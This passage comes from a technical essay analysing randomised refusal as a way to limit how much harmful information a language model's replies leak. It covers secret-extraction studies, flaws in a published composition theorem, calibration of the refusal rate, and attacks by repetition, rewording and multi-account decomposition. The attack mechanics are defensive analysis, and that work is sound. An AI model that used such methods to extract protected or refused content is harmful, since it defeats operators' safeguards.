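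Their proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a number suppresses it, even in a list of random numbers where it should occasionally appear. Over enough replies, the shortfall becomes detectable. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. That correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak heavily and those that hardly leak. When Fairoze and colleagues looked only at three leaky models, it fell to 0.50, which is meaningless with so few data points.

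Their direct manipulations are better evidence. When they placed other numbers of the same length alongside the secret, the attack recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. When they changed the wording of the instruction to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% under a terse sentence to 64% under a long, emphatic policy, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly under every wording. On at least two models, stronger instructions to hide the number made it easier to recover. As with the filter that blocks only "yes", what the model leaves out depends on the secret.

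Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in fiction. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A model then matched the word to one of two stories. The matches were right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for chance, although the word never appeared in the stories. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid every association with the word, the matches were right only 25% of the time, so a reader who knows about the avoidance can reverse the guess and be right 75% of the time.

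Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret in the same test, apparently because several models tell the same stock joke whatever the secret is. This mostly supports using a fixed safe reply, but Claude Opus 4.6 told one joke for 11 of the 15 secret words and a different one for the other four. If that pattern is stable, a reader who knows it and sees the second joke can narrow the secret from fifteen words to four, a gain of 1.32 nats. The guessing model was not given this pattern, so the test could not detect the leak. The choice between stock replies must therefore also be independent of the secret, as it is when the service picks one at random.

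The resemblance to randomised refusal is limited. In both studies the model wrote the text while the secret was in its context. Under the refusal rule, a program outside the model sends a string fixed in advance, such as an empty one, which the secret cannot influence. The assumption therefore holds as Glukhov and colleagues state it. The 2026 results show the risk of departing from it, which a service could easily do for the sake of politeness or convenience.

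A service might, for instance, let the model write its own apology instead of returning an empty reply. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which models had a protected value in context and faced a request designed to extract it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it. Three of the nine configurations never leaked the value, but using a fixed string for refusals rules out leaks through the refusal text in any configuration.

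Withholding only part of a reply is also risky. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) tests models that return a decision with scores. Two of them, Sage and Mercury Decide, withheld their chosen label in about 98% to 99% of responses. The protected answer was still recoverable, from the label or the rest of the response, in 98.3% of cases for Sage and 99.5% for Mercury Decide. When the coin lands tails, the service therefore has to withhold everything that depends on the draft.

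An empty reply can leak information through more than its text. If the service waits for the model to finish a draft before sending the empty reply, users can infer the draft's length from the delay. They can also infer it from a bill that counts the draft's words. Keeping the draft in the conversation history is also dangerous, because the model then has a secret in its context while it writes its next replies, which is the situation that Fairoze and colleagues studied. Tossing the coin before the model drafts anything removes all of these problems. It doesn't affect the proof, and it avoids generating 21 answers that nobody will read.

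The work on secret numbers is also relevant to the answers that a service does release. The requests that leaked most were dull ones, such as generating a list of numbers of a certain length, while open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. A service that varies t with the question might well have judged the dull requests safe and answered all of them. It is unclear how much this matters for dangerous knowledge. Fairoze and colleagues found leakage in their number experiments only when the instructions singled out a value to protect, and knowledge that a model picked up in training has no such label. But in a separate experiment, where the system prompt stayed the same whichever of a user's stored memories were present, they could still infer from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies, better than chance, whether a given memory was in its context. Both experiments concern material in the context,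 so they don't show whether a model trained to avoid a whole topic leaves similar traces.

### A gap in the published definition

The proof above assumed that the model never drafts a safe reply itself. The published definition makes the same assumption without stating it. It gives each possible reply y the following probability, where p(y) is the chance that the model drafts y and |S| is the number of safe replies:

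- t × p(y), if y is not a safe reply
- (1 − t) / |S|, if y is a safe reply

Probabilities must sum to 1. If the model drafts a safe reply with probability s, these sum to t(1 − s) + (1 − t), which is 1 − ts. With t = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the total is 0.95. The missing 0.05 is the chance that the coin lands heads and the draft happens to be an empty string. The slip appears in both the October 2024 preprint and the conference version, and the repair is to add the missing term to the second line:

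- t × p(y) + (1 − t) / |S|, if y is a safe reply

The total is now 1. The bound holds if safe replies still reveal no information, because the published proof uses only the first line, which was already correct.

But the repair makes that assumption harder to believe, since a model's own refusals may depend on the truth. For example, a model might learn to return an empty string whenever the answer to "Does scheme A work?" is yes, and to say "no" otherwise. With t = 0.5, the swindler always gets an empty reply if the scheme works and gets an empty reply half the time if it doesn't. An empty reply therefore raises the swindler's belief in "yes" from 50% to 67% and leaks 0.19 nats.

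Even so, the limit holds. The swindler gets an empty reply three times in four, so the expected leakage is 0.14 nats. The limit is t times the unprotected leakage, which here is half of 0.35, or 0.17. If the service marked the coin's refusals so that users could tell them from the model's own, the expected leakage would exactly equal the limit, and removing the marks can only hide information. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under their measure, further processing of a reply cannot raise its expected leakage for users who forecast the replies correctly. This is a version of the data processing inequality from information theory.

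The repaired rule therefore works even if the model's own refusals are informative, as long as the service counts them among the model's possible answers when it calculates the worst case.

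## Setting the refusal rate

The release probability is the leakage limit ε divided by the worst-case leakage, so an operator needs both numbers before starting the service. The worst-case leakage depends on the model and its users, and an operator can misestimate it. The operator also has to choose the limit, which is hard without knowing what a malicious user could do with a given number of nats of leaked information.

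### A maximum that testing can't reach

The worst case that Glukhov and colleagues use is the maximum leakage over every question a user could ask, and nobody can try them all. An operator can measure the leakage from many questions and keep the largest value, but this tested maximum may be lower than the true one and can never be higher. Any such error is dangerous, because underestimating the worst case makes t too high.

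Suppose the limit is 0.1 nats and no tested answer leaks more than 1 nat. The operator sets t at 0.1 / 1 = 0.10. If some untested question leaks 2.25 nats, a user who finds it can expect to learn 0.10 × 2.25 = 0.225 nats, which is 2.25 times the limit. Staying within the limit would have required a t of about 0.1 / 2.25 = 0.044.

A proportional overshoot like this is tolerable if the factor is small, but the rule does much worse when the tested maximum is at or below the limit, because it then sets t to 1 and no answers are randomly withheld. With a tested maximum of 0.08 nats and a true one of 2.25, every user who finds the bad question learns all 2.25 nats, or 22.5 times the limit. An operator who sets t separately for each topic should therefore be most suspicious of topics that looked harmless in testing.

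More testing helps slowly. If one question in 10,000 leaks 2.25 nats, a random test of 5,000 questions has a 61% chance of missing all such questions. A deliberate search for high-leakage questions should do better, but it still gives only a lower bound on the maximum leakage, and its result depends on the searcher's skill.

Operators cannot safely set t from published averages, because a single example can leak much more than the mean. The highest mean leakage in the preprint's experiment was 0.95 nats, but the multiple-choice example described earlier leaked 2.25 nats. Putting that mean into the formula would set t more than twice as high as the example allows.

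### A ceiling that needs no testing

As explained earlier, leakage about a single right answer can't exceed −ln(prior), which is the same as ln(1/prior). This holds for every model and every question. The operator only has to decide how low a prior to guard against:

| Lowest prior considered | Ceiling (nats) | Release probability at ε = 0.1 | Answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.39 | 7.2% | 1 in 14 |
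| 10% | 2.30 | 4.3% | 1 in 23 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.2% | 1 in 46 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.4% | 1 in 69 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 0.7% | 1 in 138 |

If there are several impermissible answers, the same ceiling holds when the operator uses the smallest of their priors. Treating different wordings of one answer as a single answer helps, because otherwise each wording has its own tiny prior.

The ceiling is strict because it assumes one answer can take a user from the prior to certainty. If no answer could leak more than 0.5 nats, the right t would be 0.2. For a 10% prior, the ceiling gives a t of 0.043, so honest users would get less than a quarter of the answers the service could safely show them.

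The ceiling rises slowly as the prior shrinks. It is only six times higher for a prior of one in a million than for one in ten. But it grows without limit, so an operator who tried to cover every possible prior would have to set t to zero. The guarantee therefore has to leave out some users, those who start out thinking the right answer is almost impossible.

An operator can get a much lower ceiling on leakage by averaging over the replies that users expect instead of the replies they get. Users who forecast correctly and give scheme A a 10% chance of working also put the chance of being told that it works at 10% or less. Their expected leakage is then at most 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.23 nats. For any prior, prior × ln(1/prior) is at most 1/e, about 0.37 nats, so at ε = 0.1 the operator could set t to 0.27 without excluding anyone.

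As with the earlier swindler who underrated the model, the safer figure is the average over the model's real replies, which has a ceiling of ln(1/prior). The other ceiling is lower because it averages over cases in which scheme A doesn't work.

### Estimating the information in a reply

A middle option between testing single questions and assuming the worst is to estimate statistically, from many replies, how much information they carry. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to tell real pairs of a reply and an attack's outcome from mismatched pairs. If replies carry no information about the outcome, the network can do no better than chance, and the better it does, the more information they must carry. Kaneko and Baldwin used three formulas to convert the network's performance into bits and kept the highest result.

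All three formulas give lower bounds, so even the highest of the three may be below the true value. An operator who treated the highest one as the worst case would make the same mistake as one who relied on a tested maximum. The estimate also averages over a fixed set of prompts, so it would miss a rare bad question even if it were exact.

The study's results on changes in leakage are more useful. The inverse law described earlier, under which doubling the information per query halves the number of queries, corresponds to an exponent of −1. Across the seven models, Kaneko and Baldwin measured exponents from −1.03 to −0.97 for attackers who adapted each prompt to the previous reply, and from −0.32 to 0.26 for attackers who only paraphrased the same request. Richer replies therefore helped the paraphrasing attackers little or not at all. An operator who tests with paraphrased prompts could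 easily conclude that what the service displays makes no difference.

Showing the model's reasoning, or the probabilities it gives to each word, added about half a bit (0.35 nats) of leakage per query and made jailbreaks up to a hundred times faster. By the inverse law, the answers alone may therefore have leaked as little as 0.005 bits per query.

A worst-case estimate therefore holds only for what the service displayed when the operator made the estimate. Suppose the worst case is 1 nat for answers alone, and showing the reasoning as well adds the same 0.35 nats. At ε = 0.1, t would then have to drop from 0.10 to 0.074. Leakage can also fall, as it did when Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' choice of words less random. An operator who can lower the true worst case in such ways can refuse less often.

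### Calibrating on a sample

Statistical methods can derive a guarantee from a finite sample, and several groups now apply them to language models. These methods allow a much higher t because they bound a rate or an average rather than a maximum.

The oldest is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose an operator draws 50 questions at random from the service's traffic, measures what each answer would leak, and finds none above 0.2 nats. The bound says how common worse answers could still be:

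1. Assume that a share r of all questions leaks more than 0.2 nats.
2. The chance that 50 random questions include none of them is (1 − r)^50.
3. Raise r until this chance falls to 5%, which happens at r = 5.8%.
4. If the true share were any larger, so clean a sample would turn up less than one time in 20. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is at most 5.8%.

If two of the 50 answers leak more than 0.2 nats, step 2 uses the chance of finding two or fewer, and the bound rises to 12.1%. If none of 300 sampled answers leaks that much, the bound is 1.0%, and it stays above zero however large the sample is.

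To get a release probability from this, the operator can assume that every answer in the bad 5.8% leaks the full 2.30 nats, the ceiling for a 10% prior, and that all the others leak 0.2:

0.942 × 0.2 + 0.058 × 2.30 ≈ 0.32 nats

Using this average instead of the worst case gives t = 0.1 / 0.32 = 0.31. The service then shows about seven times as many answers as it would under the ceiling.

Conformal risk control reaches an average more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting that can be more or less cautious and a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. Here the setting is the refusal rate and the loss is the expected leakage from one question. The operator picks the least cautious setting that satisfies:

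(sum of the losses on n sample questions + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

B is the largest loss possible, so the formula adds one imaginary question with the worst possible result and then takes the average.

Take 49 sample questions whose answers would leak 12 nats in total if the service always showed them. B is 2.30 nats and the limit is 0.1:

| Release probability | Expected leakage over 49 questions (nats) | Plain average | Average with the imaginary question |
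|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 0.098 | 0.142 |
| 0.30 | 3.6 | 0.073 | 0.118 |
| 0.22 | 2.6 | 0.054 | 0.099 |

The plain average would allow t = 0.40. The conformal rule allows only about 0.22 because it adjusts for the small sample of 49 questions. With fewer than 23 questions, the imaginary question alone would push the average above 0.1, and the service could not show any answers.

One imaginary question is enough because the next real question, if it comes from the same source as the 49, is equally likely to be any one of the 50. Its expected loss is therefore the average of the 50 losses. The operator doesn't know the next question's loss but knows that it is at most B. The choice of t also depends on the sample, so the proof compares it with the t that someone who knew all 50 losses would choose. The operator's t is never higher than that one, so it never allows more leakage.

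The two methods give different guarantees. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the conformal guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the next question. But an operator draws only one calibration sample, and an unlucky sample can set t too high for every later user. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this variation on medical images, where the target was to miss at most 10% of the diseased area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many single splits must have missed more than 10%. The Clopper–Pearson bound holds for at least 95% of the samples an operator might draw, which is more useful to someone who will draw only one.

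### A calibrated abstention method

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the Clopper–Pearson bound to decide when a model should decline to answer because it is probably wrong. They sample ten responses to each question and measure how much the responses differ in meaning. They then try many cut-offs for this difference on a calibration set with known answers. For each cut-off, they count how many answers it would let through and how many of those are wrong, and use these counts to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. They keep the most permissive cut-off whose bound is below the target.

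They tested seven models on two sets of questions, CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) and TriviaQA (free-form answers), splitting each set in half at random 100 times. These are some of the results for a 5% error target:

| Model and test | Error if it answers everything | Error among answers given | Share answered | Splits with no usable cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
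| Qwen2.5 14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 |
| Vicuna 7B, CommonsenseQA | 41.0% | none given | 0% | 100 |

The method works well for the better models, but the choice of bound matters a good deal. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, gave no usable cut-off for six of the seven models on TriviaQA in any of the 100 splits.

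Dong and Shinnou give too little attention to their Vicuna 13B result, in which the average error across the 14 splits that produced a cut-off was above the target. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts finding no cut-off as a success and so guarantees little about the rare cases where a weak model gets one. The theorem also requires a list of cut-offs fixed in advance and divides the allowed chance of failure among them, but in the experiments Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the calibration set and didn't divide that chance.

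A calibrated system's refusal rate depends heavily on the score it uses to rank its answers. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) applies a similar approach to programming tasks. With a tolerated error of 20%, its method refused about 30% of tasks, while a method that ranked them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, had to refuse over 80%.

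An operator could use the arithmetic from these methods for randomised refusal by replacing "wrong" with "leaks too much". The abstention rule is unsuitable because it uses the content of the drafts to determine whether to show one. A refusal can therefore reveal the answer, as happened with the filter that blocked only "yes".

### Questions that an adversary picks

All these guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with those in the calibration sample. This means that the order of the questions carries no information, so the next one could as easily have been in the sample. A malicious user has no reason to ask questions that resemble the sample.

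In the Clopper–Pearson example, 50 clean questions gave a t of 0.31, but up to 5.8% of questions might still leak as much as 2.30 nats. A user who asks only those can expect to learn 0.31 × 2.30, or 0.71 nats, about seven times the limit. With the conformal t of 0.22, the figure is slightly better, at 0.51 nats. Both guarantees still hold, but they limit the average over all traffic, which is not what the operator wanted to limit. If one question in 100,000 comes from such a user, that average hardly moves.

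Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the next question comes from a different source than the sample questions, the bound rises by B times the total variation distance between the two sources, summed over the sample questions. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. It is close to 1 for someone who always asks one question that ordinary users almost never ask. The extra term is then at least B, so the bound no longer limits leakage.

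They also offer two repairs. One gives more weight to the sample questions that resemble future ones, but this requires knowing how much more often new users ask each question than the sample users did, and a malicious user won't supply those figures. The other replaces each sample question's loss with the worst loss over a defined set of variations on it. This suits cases where an adversary can only alter questions in known ways. The operator still has to find the maximum loss over each set, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

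The guarantee can fail even when no adversary chooses the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested this kind of calibration with six language models and eight public data sets. When calibration and test questions came from the same data set, only one of 261 certified settings exceeded its target over five random splits. When Kotte calibrated on one data set and tested on another, such as a different collection of factual questions, the error rate exceeded its 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. These transfers were hard, because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions and could have met the target only by abstaining heavily.

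Updating the threshold as errors came in didn't help, and the method again missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that learned the right answer to every question, including those it had declined, had no violations. Kotte also proves that if the questions may change arbitrarily, a method that gets feedback only on the answers it shows can always be forced into a violation. The operator of a randomised refusal service gets even less feedback, since users don't report what they have come to believe.

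Calibration is therefore a reasonable way to limit average leakage over ordinary traffic. When someone chooses the question to extract harmful information, however, the ceiling ln(1/prior) is the only one of these figures that doesn't depend on having sampled the right questions.

### What a limit in nats allows

The limit ε is easier to choose once it is expressed as a chance of success. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, give a formula for this. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of m values, so that a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/m. If a user receives at most ε nats of mutual information about it, the average success rate r must satisfy:

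r ln(r × m) + (1 − r) ln[ (1 − r) / (1 − 1/m) ] ≤ ε

For a question with four options, a success rate of 46% gives:

0.46 × ln 1.84 + 0.54 × ln 0.72 ≈ 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10

A limit of 0.1 nats on mutual information allows average success to rise from 25% to about 46%. A leakage limit gives the same assurance only if it counts all four options as impermissible and the user predicts the replies correctly.

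This 46% is a ceiling for any method of limiting information, and randomised refusal stays well below it when one answer could settle the question. Such an answer carries ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so t is 0.1 / 1.39 = 0.072. The user sees the answer 7.2% of the time and guesses blindly otherwise, which gives a success rate of 30%. The same calculation for a secret six-digit code, which contains 13.8 nats, shows how much the meaning of ε depends on the secret:

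| Limit (nats) | Four options, any method | Four options, randomised refusal | Six-digit code, any method | Six-digit code, randomised refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 25.5% | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 30% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 91% | 79% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Yuan and colleagues calculate that a leakage limit of 4 nats allows a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code, and that keeping the chance to 0.1% requires a limit of 0.006 nats. At 0.1 nats, the chance is only about 1%, but that is about 12,000 times the chance of a blind guess. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the code opens and how many people are trying to guess it.

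They use these figures to set a budget in a system that protects users from the provider, the reverse of the problem here. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger cloud model helps write the answer without seeing the document. For each word, a "leakage ledger" on the device adds to a running total based on how far the document shifted the choice of word from what the cloud model's own probabilities would have produced. When the total reaches the budget, the document stops influencing the answer.

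To test the system, Yuan and colleagues hid six-digit codes in documents and asked for them. With no limit on leakage, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, it appeared in none. The theorem gives no guarantee at 16 nats, since the whole code contains only 13.8, and by the Clopper–Pearson bound, 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%. The protection also sharply reduced accuracy on mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud model. With no limit, the system used an average of 72 nats per answer and raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 83%. With a budget of 16 nats, accuracy was about 2%, the same as for the cloud model working without the numbers. The system counts every private detail against the budget, harmful or not, so these totals don't carry over to a limit that counts only harmful answers. But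 they suggest that a limit chosen for strong protection can be far smaller than what a useful answer uses.

An operator can also choose t without ε, by deciding what success rate to tolerate. A user who asks one question about a secret with m equally likely values succeeds with probability at most t + (1 − t)/m, however revealing the answer is. Keeping success at or below 30% on a four-option question requires t to be no more than 0.067, and keeping it at or below 0.1% for a six-digit code requires a t of about 0.001 or less.

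This method needs no estimate of the worst case and is probably better for a topic known to be dangerous, but it treats every answer as if it gave the whole secret away. The worst-case estimate is useful only where an operator wants to refuse less often because the answers leak little. If no answer on some topic could leak more than 0.1 nats, the service could show all of them and success on a four-option question would still be at most 46%. But the operator would have to be sure of the 0.1 limit, and testing can't establish that.

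## Repeated and combined questions

The leakage limit covers one question at a time. After a refusal, a malicious user can send the same question again. They can also ask several related questions and combine the answers, or spread the questions over many accounts.

### Asking again after a refusal

Take the earlier example, in which one answer can teach 2.25 nats, the limit ε is 0.1 nats and the release probability t is 0.044. If the service makes a new toss whenever the user resends the question, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − t)^k. Sixteen attempts make success more likely than not, and fifty release the answer about 90% of the time. These figures assume that the model gives the same answer each time:

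| Attempts (k) | Chance of seeing the answer | Expected leakage (nats) | Bound kε (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 66% | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 89% | 2.01 | 5.0 |

The bound in the last column is correct, because each new toss adds at most t × 2.25, or about 0.1 nats, to the expected total. But it becomes useless at the 24th question, when kε passes 2.30 nats, the ceiling for a 10% prior.

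The service could lower t to allow for repeats. To keep total leakage across fifty attempts at 0.1 nats, it could answer only about one question in 1,100. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the release probability can become quite low once a service allows for several questions.

### Remembering the toss

A less demanding remedy is to toss a coin once for each question and reuse the result. A user who resends the question then gets the same outcome every time, and the expected leakage stays at 0.1 nats.

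Privacy engineers adopted this remedy for Warner's survey method. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used on a limited scale to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. It shows that using fresh randomness for each reply can reveal the true answer. Suppose a program gives its true yes-or-no answer three times in four, and a server asks it the same question 100 times and gets 75 yeses and 25 noes. Starting from even odds, each yes multiplies the odds that the truth is yes by three and each no divides them by three, so they end at 3^50 to 1. The chance that the truth is no is then about 1.4 × 10^−24.

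RAPPOR therefore randomises each value once, stores the noisy version and bases all later reports on it. A long series of reports can reveal the stored version, but not the true value. RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to every report, because a constant reply could be used to track the user. Randomised refusal doesn't need this step, since the service can already identify the account asking.

The service must store the answer along with the toss. If it stored only the toss, a user who won it could request as many new answers as they liked and learn more than the worst case for one answer allows. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, with independent errors. One "yes" raises a user's belief from 50% to 70%, but three in a row raise it to 93%.

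The main weakness of a remembered toss is that users can reword the question. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a tool that adds noise to database counts and always gives the same query the same noise, so users gain nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers. In earlier versions, its developers put considerable effort into stopping users from getting fresh noise by writing one query in several forms. Diffix Elm restricts the query language so that those alternative forms aren't available. A service that accepts ordinary English can't impose that restriction, so a user who finds fifty wordings that the service treats as new questions again has a 90% chance of success.

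The service can try to recognise rewordings, but it must compare the questions, not the draft answers. Suppose it reuses a coin toss whenever two draft answers match, and a swindler has already seen it release the answer "no" to a harmless question. Any later question whose draft answer is "no" will then get through. If the swindler asks whether scheme A works and gets a refusal, he can infer that the draft answer is not "no".

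The operator also has to decide whether accounts share a toss. If each account has its own, a user can open a second account to get another chance at an answer. If all accounts share one toss per question, new accounts don't help, but about 95.6% of questions are permanently refused to everyone, including benign users.

A system that recognised every rewording of a question could still leak a secret through different questions that bear on it. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that stored noise fully protects a value only if it stays the same or its changes are uncorrelated. Their extreme example is a program that reports a person's age in days. The age changes daily, so each report gets new noise, but every report gives information about the same birthday.

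### The published theorem on combined questions

Glukhov and colleagues offer a theorem for a user who asks k different questions. It applies when the user fixes the questions in advance and asks them in separate conversations, so that the service can't take earlier replies into account. If no single reply leaks more than ε on average, the theorem says:

leakage from k replies ≤ kε + dep_2 + dep_3 + … + dep_k

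Each dependence term measures how well the earlier replies predict the next one for someone who already knows the true answer:

dep_j = Σ_{a in A_q} p(a) Σ p(y_1, …, y_j | a) ln [ p(y_1, …, y_j | a) / ( p(y_1, …, y_{j−1} | a) p(y_j | a) ) ]

Here y_1 to y_j are the replies and A_q is the set of impermissible answers, as before. If the truth determines what the model says, the earlier replies add nothing to the prediction, so every dependence term is zero. Leakage then adds up over the questions, according to the conference version by Glukhov and colleagues.

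### A counterexample

The theorem is false as stated, and a small example that doesn't appear in the paper is enough to show it. Suppose three schemes are equally likely to be the one that works, and only scheme A is impermissible. A swindler asks two questions and gets truthful replies:

| Scheme that works | "Is it A or B?" | "Is it A or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |

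Take one reply on its own. A yes has a probability of 2/3 and raises the belief in A from 1/3 to 1/2, while a no lowers it to zero and leaks nothing. The expected leakage is:

2/3 × 1/2 × ln(3/2) = (1/3) ln(3/2) ≈ 0.135 nats

Both replies together identify the scheme. One time in three they are both yes, and the belief in A rises to certainty:

(1/3) ln 3 ≈ 0.366 nats

The truth determines both replies, so the dependence term is zero. If no other question reveals anything, ε is 0.135 and the theorem's limit is 0.270 nats, but the actual leakage is about 35% higher. The gap is wider if the average covers only the replies the model gives when A is the working scheme, in which case the leakage is 1.10 nats and the limit is 0.41.

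The theorem fails here because the replies complement each other. Each "yes" rules out one harmless scheme, and the second is more useful than the first because it raises the swindler's belief from one half to certainty.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof adds one reply at a time. At each step it must show that the new reply, y, adds no more than its own leakage plus its dependence term. With h for the earlier replies, the last line works out the margin by which this holds:

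margin = Σ p(h, a, y) ln [ p(h, y) / ( p(h) p(y) ) ]

At this step, the proof sums the margin over every possible answer a. That sum is the mutual information between the new reply and the earlier ones, which is never negative. But leakage counts only impermissible answers, so the sum should include only those, and then it can be negative.

In the example, only scheme A contributes to the margin. Both replies are yes with probability 1/3, compared with 4/9 if they were independent with the same individual probabilities. The margin is therefore (1/3) ln(3/4), or about −0.096 nats, and the leakage exceeds the theorem's limit by exactly the absolute value of this margin. The October 2024 preprint and the conference version contain the same faulty step.

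### The repair and its price

The proof works if every quantity in it counts all answers, including harmless ones. The service then has to limit the full mutual information of each reply instead of its leakage. For users who forecast the replies correctly, this limits leakage too, because harmless answers also contribute zero or more on average, so leakage never exceeds mutual information. Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022) had already proved in *Pufferfish Privacy* that mutual-information limits compose in a family of privacy definitions that generalises differential privacy, and their work inspired Glukhov and colleagues.

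The repair makes the service answer less often. In the example, one reply carries 0.637 nats of mutual information but leaks only 0.135, so with ε at 0.1 the release probability falls from 0.74 to 0.16. The repair also penalises a user's growing confidence in a harmless answer, which Glukhov and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The ceiling ln(1/prior) gives another way out that needs no composition theorem. With probability (1 − t)^k the user sees no answers and learns nothing. Otherwise the user learns at most ln(1/prior), however many answers arrive and however well they fit together. So:

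expected leakage ≤ [1 − (1 − t)^k] × ln(1/prior) ≤ k × t × ln(1/prior)

If the service sets t to ε / ln(1/prior), the right-hand side equals kε. This argument allows any dependence between replies, and it covers a user who chooses each question after reading the previous reply, which the published theorem doesn't. It is the strictest of the three choices in this example, where the target for two questions is 0.2 nats:

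| What the service divides ε by | Value (nats) | Release probability | Expected leakage from both questions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of one reply | 0.135 | 0.74 | 0.252 |
| Mutual information of one reply | 0.637 | 0.16 | 0.045 |
| Ceiling ln(1/prior) | 1.099 | 0.091 | 0.025 |

Random release removes much of the excess by itself. The replies can complement each other only if both appear, which happens with probability t²:

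expected leakage from both questions = 2t × 0.135 + t² × 0.096

At t = 0.74 the second term adds 26% to the first, and at t = 0.044 it adds less than 2%. So the error in the theorem hardly matters for two questions and a low release probability, but it matters more as the number of questions grows. Fifty questions form 1,225 pairs, and at t = 0.044 a user can expect to see both answers for about two of those pairs.

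Fresh tosses also undo the advantage. If the service remembers one toss for each question, a user who needs two particular answers will see both about 0.2% of the time. If it tosses again on every attempt, the user can repeat each question until its answer appears, which takes an average of about 45 attempts in total.

### Replies that reveal nothing alone

In the worst cases, replies that leak nothing individually reveal the secret when combined. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for databases. Suppose the secret is whether a certain statement about the database is true. The mechanism publishes the real database alongside a decoy for which the statement has the opposite truth value, and always lists first the database for which the statement is true. A reader who sees one pair can't tell which database is real, so their belief about the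 secret doesn't change. If the mechanism runs again with a new decoy, the reader can identify the real database because it appears in both pairs, and can then check whether the statement is true.

The example is artificial, as Bai and colleagues say, but it exposes a weakness in any rule that sets t from single replies. One reply has zero leakage and zero mutual information, so both versions of the rule would set t to 1 and release everything. The theorem's dependence term is large here because the two outputs share a database, but an operator who never measures that term won't notice the problem. The ceiling still works, because it doesn't depend on what any single reply reveals.

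Bai and colleagues prove that limits based on an attacker's beliefs add up reliably only if the mechanism also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. Randomised refusal can't satisfy them, because an answer that is certain under one truth may be impossible under another.

### Many accounts

All these calculations count the questions that one person asks, but a service can count only those that it can link. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, August 2026) studies what happens when it can't link them. The paper sets limits for a wide class of defences that includes randomised refusal, though it doesn't test randomised refusal itself.

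Researchers built 91 synthetic programming tasks that commercial models refuse to do when asked directly. The tasks split into 365 parts in total, each of which a service will supply separately. The researchers also collected 11,393 matched benign requests for the same parts from simulated users who don't combine them into a harmful whole. An attack succeeds when one party obtains every part of a task.

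The theory assumes that the defender sees all past requests, knows exactly which part each one would supply and knows which requests come from linkable accounts. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who pools the answers afterwards. If an attacker's request for a part looks just like the benign ones, the defender can't block it without blocking the benign requests at the same rate.

The cheapest defence is to pick, for each task, the part that benign users request least, and block only that. Let D be the number of benign requests this would block if the defender did it for every task, and let B be the expected number it is willing to block. When the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest achievable rate of attack success is:

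1 − B / D, or 0 if B is larger than D

The defender reaches this rate with one private coin toss per campaign (a complete run of the attack). If the coin lands heads, the defender blocks the chosen part of every task; otherwise it blocks nothing. Separate tosses for each task would give the same success rate on any single task, but would work much less well against an attacker who needs only one success. If each of 91 tasks independently has a 10% chance of getting through, at least one almost certainly will. With a shared toss, the chance that anything gets through stays at 10%.

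In this model, full protection requires blocking a large share of benign requests. With exactly one benign request for each of the 365 parts, the defender has to block 91 of them, or 24.93%. With the 11,393 matched requests, it has to block 1,998, or 17.54%. Protecting only the quarter of tasks that require the least blocking means blocking 2.23%.

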